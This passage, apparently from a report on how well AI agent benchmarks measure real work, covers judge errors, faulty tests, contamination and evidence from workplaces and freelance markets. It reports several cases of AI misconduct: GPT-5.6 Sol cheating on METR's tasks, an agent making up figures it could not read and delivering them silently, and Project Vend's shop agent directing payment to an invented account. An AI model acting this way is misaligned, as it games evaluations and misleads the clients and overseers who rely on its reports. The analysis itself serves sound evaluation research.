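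This doesn't fully explain why the judge did worse on newer models, since it was no better at opening 3D files when it graded the older ones. The older models' faults were probably easier to see. A childlike drawing is obviously bad, while a polished image of a bad 3D model needs a closer look. The newer agents' process may also have contributed. A second AI agent, the critic, reviewed their deliverables, and they kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. Work that one AI reviewer approves is more likely to be approved by another, whether or not a client would accept it.

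OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval uses GPT-5, and it agreed less closely with human experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own output. On average the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than experts agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 55.6%, the grader was ten points better than chance and the experts were fifteen points better. The grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because they required web access or programming languages other than Python, so OpenAI excluded them.

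AI judges do better with narrow questions. In APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues used a judge that checks one criterion at a time, and its grades matched the experts' on 98.5% of criteria. But a typical task has four criteria, so if errors are independent, the judge grades all four correctly about 94% of the time.

### Software tests with faults of their own

A software test isn't affected by fatigue or attractive presentation, but it can give the wrong grade every time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair. Its repair has to pass hidden tests that the original programmers wrote for their own solution.

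OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, a programmer had fixed three related bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one. The remaining faulty problems had other kinds of faults.

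The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among those that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, partly because the set includes only problems whose original repairs the projects had accepted. But a good repair can come with tests that reject other good repairs, so a project's acceptance of a repair is weak evidence that the tests are fair.

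If models always failed the 82 faulty problems, no score could exceed 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models seemed to be close to the limit. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting the description doesn't call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions, which they had evidently seen in training. So although the faulty tests lower scores, remembered solutions raise them, especially on problems where the tests demand something a model could hardly guess.

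OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Only flagged tasks got this closer review.

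Three of the four common faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores: tests that are too strict, task descriptions that leave out requirements, and task descriptions that mislead the model. The fourth, tests that check too little, raises scores because an incomplete repair can pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

By the engineers' count, that leaves about 25% of tasks with a fault that works against the model. If models always failed these tasks, the best possible score would be about 75%, but the actual best was 80.3%, so at least one model must have passed about 36 of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements or already known the solutions, or the faults may have been milder than the engineers thought. OpenAI had found far fewer signs that models remembered solutions in SWE-bench Pro than in the older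 set.

### Passing tests and acceptable work

Tests also leave out much of what makes code acceptable to other programmers. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide which changes to merge into the main code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two such projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand. Four of these had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

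All four of the agent's submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done something useful, even though its work failed a strict standard. The estimates are rough, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

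METR (2026) followed this in March with a larger study. Four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

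Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers would accept 25 of its changes. Its adjusted rate is 25%/0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below its test score. The average gap for the five models was 24 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original fault.

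METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap in the example would still be about 15 to 29 points.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems with style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points may not apply to late-2026 models. Maintainers are also stricter than many freelance clients, who may never read the code of a website they bought. METR nevertheless suspects that UpBench and GDPval-AA need similar caution, though it tested neither.

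The maintainers also looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one problem. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A faulty test changes the grade only if the agent's solution is otherwise good, and many of the failed changes were probably bad. OpenAI also chose to audit the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

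### How cheating changes a time horizon

A model can also pass a task by breaking its rules. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the estimated time horizon depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

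| Attempts with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The results differ so much because the test has few long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day, so a horizon of 270 hours comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. In the simple version of the curve with b equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds on 41% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours succeeds on 94%. Different grades on a handful of long tasks can therefore make the horizon more than twenty times longer.

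Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for predicting how often a client would get usable work. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have managed it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it may not be able to do. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. It also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different result from the same model.

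The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Transformer notes that, at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

### Which errors change the order of models

An error changes the order of models only if it affects some of them more than others.

| Error | Effect on scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
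| Human judges make random mistakes in comparisons | Pulls win rates toward 50% | Little, with enough comparisons |
| Human judges fail acceptable work | Lowers them | Little, if judges are equally strict with every model |
| An automated judge misses hidden faults | Raises them, most for newer models | Small in the Remote Labor Index experiment |
| An automated judge favours related models | Raises those models' scores | Can change them |
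| Tests demand unstated details | Lowers them | Little, unless some models remember the solutions |
| Tests check too little | Raises them | Can change them if some models do more careless work |
| Models saw the solutions in training | Raises them | Can change them |
| Cheating counts as success | Raises them | Can change them greatly |

In METR's study with maintainers, GPT-5's code was of much lower quality than the Anthropic models' code, so a test that ignores quality ranks GPT-5 too high relative to them. METR also found signs that the share of code that maintainers accepted was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

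Errors in the 2025 grading can't explain the rise in the Remote Labor Index. Even if the best agent's true rate in 2025 was 8.2%, the highest that the researchers' check allows, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would still be five times as high. A more serious possibility is that human judges, who have about 20 minutes for each project, have also started to miss faults in work that looks polished. Specialists could test this by opening Fable 5.2's 99 successful projects in the original professional software and grading them again.

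## Checks on the set-up, the sample and the reporter

Two scores may not be comparable even if both were graded correctly. The agents may have had different tools, time or money. A different set of projects or a second attempt could also have changed either result. Most of the organisations that publish the scores also sell AI models, expert labour or data, and outsiders can rerun only some of the tests.

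### What changed around the models

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the Remote Labor Index replaced almost all of the set-up around the models. The table combines details from Mazeika and colleagues, Brand and Burnham, and the Center for AI Safety.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; a command line or virtual desktop for other models | Claude Code or Codex, plus a tool for operating a desktop |
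| Time per project | One hour by default on the virtual desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | Over 30 professional applications |
| Checking | Instructions to one model to inspect its work with screenshots | A second agent, the critic, that demands revisions |

The 2025 agents spent $2.34 on average and all stopped before reaching the $30 limit, so a higher limit alone would have changed nothing. Agents tend to stop early because they miss the faults in their own work. The critic makes them keep revising, so a bigger budget pays for more revisions. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but does not report scores with and without it.

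The one-hour limit probably mattered more, though perhaps not for the best agent, Manus, which scored the 2.5%. Brand and Burnham say the limit applied to the original runs in general, but Mazeika and colleagues mention it only for the virtual desktop. Manus ran as its maker's own product, so the limit may not have applied to it.

Only GPT-5 ran in two scaffolds in the first round. It completed four projects with the command line and two on the virtual desktop. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models could not yet make full use of a desktop, but a gap of two projects could easily be chance. The command line also had disadvantages. Its instructions strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Google's Veo 3, whose weaknesses could leave garbled text in the videos.

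### How much of the rise came from the models

To separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up, testers would have to run an old model in the new set-up and a new model in the old one. The Center for AI Safety reports neither experiment. The best score rose from 6 projects to 38, and even both experiments might not show how many of the 32 extra projects were due to each cause. Suppose the new set-up would have raised the old model's score from 6 projects to 10, and the new model's from 16 to 38. The set-up would then add 4 projects for the old model and 22 for the new one. A difference like this is likely, because extra hours help only a model that can find and repair its mistakes.

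Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already installed more software and considerably extended the time limit when they ran Claude Opus 4.5, which completed only nine projects. As a rough estimate, better tools and more time therefore helped this late-2025 model little, at least without the critic.

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 18 projects in the same scaffold. That is more than half of the 32-project rise, so the models probably account for most of the rise. But Fable 5 also had three times the budget. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable costs more per token, but if its tokens cost less than three times as much as Opus's, Fable could also use more tokens. The Center has left the effect of spending for a later study.

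Prices could also affect the comparison between Fable 5.1, which completed 43 projects, and Fable 5.2, which completed 99. Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, an article on the French business site Journal du Net. Fable 5.2 costs $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the $150 budget still applied and all of it went on output, it would buy 3.75 million tokens instead of 3 million. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 works up to 30% faster. A quarter more text is unlikely to have more than doubled the number of completed projects, but rerunning Fable 5.1 with a larger budget would show whether it did.

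Brand and Burnham have similar doubts about APEX-Agents, where the agent must find the right files for banking, consulting and legal tasks. Its scaffold repeats a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. The model has 79 tools, some for jobs as narrow as editing a document's footer, and must add them to its context or remove them as it works. Many only repackage well-known Python libraries. Those libraries probably appear often in training data, but the model must learn the new tools' commands during the task, so Brand and Burnham expect that models would do better with a coding scaffold such as Claude Code. If they are right, the early APEX-Agents scores partly measure how well a model handles an awkward set of tools.

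### Which gaps are too small to rank models

The 240 projects are a sample of the work that clients might commission, and the same agent would score differently on another sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the rate the agent would achieve over a very large number of similar projects. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain that rate.

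The simplest formula works badly when there are only a few successes. Wilson's method is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the share of projects completed, n is the number of projects, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 1.2% to 5.3% for 6 successes out of 240, and 11.8% to 21.0% for 38 successes.

| Model | Projects completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
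| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41 | 12.8% to 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 13.6% to 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

Sampling error could explain most of the differences between neighbours on the leaderboard, but not the rise from Manus to Fable 5 or Fable 5.2's lead over everything else. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of projects, two models scoring near 2.5% would have to be about 7 projects apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. The best and worst agents in the first round were only 4 apart. Near 20%, the gap would have to be about 17 projects, but Opus 5.5 is only 10 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 13 ahead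 of Fable 5's score from July.

But all the models attempted the same projects, so a smaller gap can sometimes be enough. Suppose Opus 5.5 completed the 41 projects that Gemini completed, plus ten others. If the two models were equally good, all ten of those projects would go to the same model only about once in 500 times. Suppose instead that both models completed the same 21 projects, and that Opus completed another 30 alone and Gemini another 20. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The leaderboard totals are the same in both cases. Scale Labs could make its ranking more informative by publishing which projects each model completed, even without describing them.

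GDPval has a less obvious sampling problem, because each model's 1,980 comparisons cover only 220 tasks, with nine judgements on each. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be about 2 points if all the comparisons were independent, and nearly 7 if the nine judgements on each task always matched. The real margin is between these, so GPT-5.2 Pro's three-point lead over GPT-5.2 on wins or ties could be chance.

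### What a single attempt hides

An agent can fail a project on one run and complete it on the next with the same brief and scaffold. The model generates text partly at random, and an early difference can change the rest of the work.

One attempt per project isn't enough to show whether an agent would complete the same projects again. Of two agents that each complete 38 of 240 projects, one might always complete the same 38 and fail the rest, while the other has a 15.8% chance of completing any project. If both tried again, the first would still complete 38, and the second would usually complete between 27 and 49. The second would repeat only about six of its original successes. A client could rely on the first agent for certain jobs but wouldn't know which jobs to give the second.

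APEX-Agents avoids this problem by giving each agent eight attempts. Another approach is to count only tasks on which every attempt succeeds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, an Artificial Analysis test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it missed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. A score that requires five correct attempts therefore can't be compared with an ordinary average.

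Testers also raise scores slightly when they run an agent in several ways and publish the best result. Scale Labs reports the better of each agent's results in the two original environments. If an agent completed six projects on average in each environment, the better of its two results would average more than seven.

### Seeing the answers in advance

A score is contaminated if the model had access to the answers, or to information that a worker would not have had. This can happen in training, if the tasks or solutions are public, or during the test, if the agent can search the web.

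Of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed, APEX-Agents is the most vulnerable to models training on its tasks, because all 480 are public. GDPval's scores come from its 220 public tasks. Only ten of the Remote Labor Index's projects are public, so memorising all of them would raise a model's score by at most 4.2 percentage points.

Web access also creates a risk that agents will find finished work online. Some of the finished work in the Remote Labor Index is online, mostly from projects that Mazeika and colleagues found outside Upwork. The researchers say that none of the briefs can be found by searching and that none of the online work can be downloaded as a complete deliverable. They also block the relevant websites. Brand and Burnham point out that a blocklist would miss any copies that an archive or another site may host. Blocking websites also doesn't address material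 that the model saw in training.

More than half of GDPval's tasks are research tasks that depend on the live web. Brand and Burnham tested the links in the public tasks and found that two tasks had broken links, which could make those tasks harder. In 11 of the 220 tasks, about 5%, models can look up later events. If this hindsight raised a model's win-or-tie rate on those 11 from 50% to 100%, its overall score would rise by 2.5 points. That is too little to explain the progress on GDPval, but it is nearly as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2. Turning off web access would not fully solve the problem, because newer models may have learned about the same events in training.

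Private tasks are the best protection against memorised answers. Artificial Analysis has increased the share of hidden tests in its overall index from 20% to 45%, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the private tasks to its maker's servers, so testers have to trust the company not to train on them.

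A developer can also prepare a model for a private test without seeing the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to a school teaching to the SAT. For example, a company could buy thousands of old freelance projects and train a model on them. The model might then be better at real freelance work of the same kind, but its higher score would be weaker evidence that it had improved at anything else.

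### Who publishes the scores

Private tasks also prevent outsiders from checking a result, which matters more when the publisher has an interest in it.

| Test | Publisher | Interest | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | Sells AI models | Reruns of the public tasks with AI judges |
| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI | Sells AI models | Reruns of the public tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | The first warns about AI's dangers; the second sells data to AI developers | None on the private projects |
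| UpBench | Upwork | Sells human work alongside AI | No known rerun |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | Sells expert labour and data | Reruns with other set-ups |

OpenAI scores both its own models and its rivals' on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 in the first results, so OpenAI did not simply design a test that its own model would win. But the set-ups differed. OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while Claude ran through Anthropic's website. Brand and Burnham found no details of the set-up for Gemini or Grok. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 for internal use, and nobody outside the company can check its claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

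It is harder to say which results would suit the data companies. Low scores suggest that AI developers need more of the expert data that Scale AI and Mercor sell, while rising scores suggest that such data is useful. The Center for AI Safety has a clearer interest in results that show rapid progress, because they support its warnings. Welingelichte Kringen reports that when Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, the Center wrote on X that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But the Center kept using human judges after its automated judge had given much higher scores, and it published Fable 5's corrected, slightly lower result.

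Upwork's main finding is that agents complete more jobs with advice from human experts, which suits the company because it sells both. The experiment did not include a second attempt without advice, a control that could have weakened this conclusion. Upwork's interests also overlap with OpenAI's because the two companies jointly researched demand for freelancers in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*.

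Outsiders have reproduced parts of these results, but not the headline figures. Tan and colleagues ran newer models on SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks and also found that agents can solve a substantial share of them. Artificial Analysis reran GDPval's public tasks, but its reruns can check only how the models rank. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.2, and Brand and Burnham concluded that Opus might beat the 74% record if OpenAI tested it. Outsiders can use the Remote Labor Index's ten public projects and the code for the judges' viewer to check its procedure, but not the 41.3% figure.

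The closest thing to an independent check is Epoch AI's test on different work. Epoch AI collected tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded AI by the standards it expects of people. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models, including these two, met the standard for an employee. This is consistent with the Remote Labor Index, where the best agents also fall short of the professional on most projects, but it doesn't confirm Fable 5.2's large lead there. Epoch AI doesn't sell models or freelance labour, but its staff were testing whether AI could do their own jobs, so they may not be neutral either.

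### Details to check before comparing two scores

A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know the following about each:

- the version of the benchmark and the tasks that count toward the score
- the exact model and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting
- the scaffold, software, web access, time limit and budget
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, the best attempt or success every time
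- how the testers treat ties and partial credit, and whether people, an AI judge or a program did the grading
- who ran the test, and when

Several of these differed in a comparison that OpenAI published in November 2026. The company said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional workflows, at about 5% of the cost per task. These are partial-credit scores, so the lead does not mean Astra completed 5.5% more of the tasks. Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi complains that OpenAI selects such graphs to flatter its models and that the maximum setting makes Fable look needlessly expensive.

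The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's includes all 122, while Fable's includes 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, the missing nine could move its score by up to 3.7 points in either direction, which is less than the 5.5-point gap. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With pass-or-fail grades near 50%, scores from two separate samples of this size would have to differ by about 13 points to rule out chance with the usual confidence. Partial credit and shared tasks lower that threshold, but without the results for each task, nobody can tell whether they lower it to 5.5 points.

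A change of benchmark version can also remove a lead. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests twice in the next seven days, after which both models scored 53.

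## Evidence from workplaces and freelance markets

If better benchmark scores mean better results in practice, the improvement should show up in how long tasks take, what companies release and what clients buy. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with older models than those that now lead the benchmarks. Their results don't follow the scores closely, especially on freelance platforms, where demand for some work fell years before agents could complete whole projects.

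### The same tasks done by people and by agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four AI agents working on a shared set of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance data, designing a logo and building a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three people through Upwork and let them use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source scaffold OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other using Claude Sonnet 4.

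The researchers logged actions and screenshots, then used a language model to group them into larger steps, such as formatting a data sheet. People and agents shared 83% of these steps, almost always in the same order. People carried them out by moving between programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including visual design.

On tasks that both the people and the agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. The agents also took 96.6% fewer actions. The paper's introduction gives a range of 88.3% to 96.6% for speed, although only the lower figure measures time.

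The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, as measured by programs that checked the results at several points in each task. One agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports that the client had supplied and searched the web for replacements. This did little harm because the reports were public, but an agent couldn't replace a client's private files that way.

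Invented data also make the savings harder to realise, because a client can see an empty cell but has to compare a plausible number with the original bill to know it's wrong. Using Claude instead of a person saves $22.40 per task, which would pay for about 45 minutes of checking at $30 an hour. Wang and colleagues don't include checking in their costs, although they say people may still need to do it.

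The people and agents in the study did the same tasks, so their performance can be compared directly. But the study was small and used 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that their five skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 computer-based occupations, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that work an agent can do.

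About a quarter of the recordings of human workers involved AI tools. People who used AI for a single step, such as collecting ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. People who gave AI the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to review and debug the result. But the first figure comes from only about nine recordings and the second from about three, and the workers chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to give AI the whole task, in which case they might have been slower anyway.

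The researchers also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Like Upwork's feedback experiments, this suggests that a little human help can enable an agent to complete a job it had failed, though it is only one example.

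### Programmers with and without AI

In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR avoided the problem of workers choosing how to use AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

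Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the AI tools slowed these developers down, but it doesn't show that AI would slow down beginners or people working on unfamiliar code. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could be badly wrong.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

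METR warned in February 2026 that these estimates were unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, a developer might have ten equally long tasks, with AI saving 60% of the time on four of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer submits only the six tasks where AI saves no time, the trial will measure no saving. Random assignment can't correct for this because it covers only the submitted tasks.

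METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates and decided to change the experiment's design. The results fit the idea that newer tools help experienced developers more than early-2025 tools did, but don't show how much more.

Even if programmers write code faster, users may not get more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper estimate, coding activity per release more than doubled. Someone still has to decide what to build and to review, test and release the code, so faster coding may just create a backlog at one of these stages. Releases might also have become larger, in which case counting them understates the gain. Unless the tools are assigned at random, attributing the changes to AI also assumes that the developers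 who adopted it would otherwise have kept working at about the same pace.

The wider evidence from companies is thin. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study from the financial-technology company Ramp, describes as limited the evidence on how business spending on AI interacts with employment. In a press release from Upwork (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom mentions a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which most firms reported little measurable impact from AI. Bloom advises Upwork, and the survey relies on executives' own judgement, but its result is consistent with a large rise in activity and a much smaller rise in finished products.

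### An agent in charge of a shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic tested whether a model could run a small business. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop.

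The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The company used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock, and made it follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Adding a second agent as a manager helped little. Employees could still talk the agents into mistakes. The agents were once ready to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions, until someone pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

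A shop's accounts measure success more directly than a judge's opinion of a file. The agent also had to deal with bargaining customers and the consequences of its earlier mistakes, which are absent from a one-shot benchmark task. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures together, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. The experiment had no human-run shop for comparison, and many customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent's limits.

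### Freelancers' work after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms have records of millions of contracts, far more work than any experiment could cover. Most studies of these records compare types of work that AI affects more with types that it affects less, before and after the release of an AI tool. This method is called difference-in-differences, and its simplest form is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

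Here A₀ and A₁ are the average outcomes in the more affected work before and after the release, and B₀ and B₁ are the same averages for the less affected work. If copyeditors' contracts fall by 5% and video editors' by 3%, the estimated effect is a fall of about 2%. The estimate is causal only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the release, which is called the parallel trends assumption.

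In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou summarise the results of applying this method to Upwork records. The sample was 92,547 freelancers, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers in jobs such as copyediting and proofreading had about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers in less affected work. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier in 2022, had an effect of the same size on freelancers such as graphic designers.

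The same pattern followed two releases, at different times and in different types of work, which strengthens the case that AI caused the declines. An unrelated slump in demand for writing would not explain why designers lost work after the image generators came out. The study covers only the first six to eight months after each release, and the declines were still growing at the end of that period. Freelancers with better records lost more work and income than others in the same occupation, perhaps because AI helped less experienced competitors produce similar work.

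A study of job postings found a much larger effect. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports nearly two million postings and a drop of about 30% in demand for writing within eight months of ChatGPT's launch.

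Hui, Reshef and Zhou found a 2% drop in contracts that freelancers won, while the other study found a 21% drop in jobs that clients advertised. Postings can fall faster than contracts if many of the missing postings would never have led to a hire. The studies also group occupations differently, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that the effect grew.

Both percentages measure change relative to less affected work, not how much the whole market shrank. If contracts for writing rose by 3% while contracts for less affected work rose by 5%, the method would still give a fall of about 2%. If AI also reduced demand for the less affected work, the method would underestimate AI's total effect.

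### Price and reputation in hiring

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines whether clients now choose freelancers differently, using records of 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts from the beginning of 2021 to March 2026. Contracts in the types of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work after ChatGPT's release, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters of the data.

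To study hiring, Siddiq and Zhang divided each worker's profile into four blocks: self-description, education and past employment, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They call the first three "human capital". A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, and a statistical model used these and the other details to predict how many contracts each worker would win each quarter.

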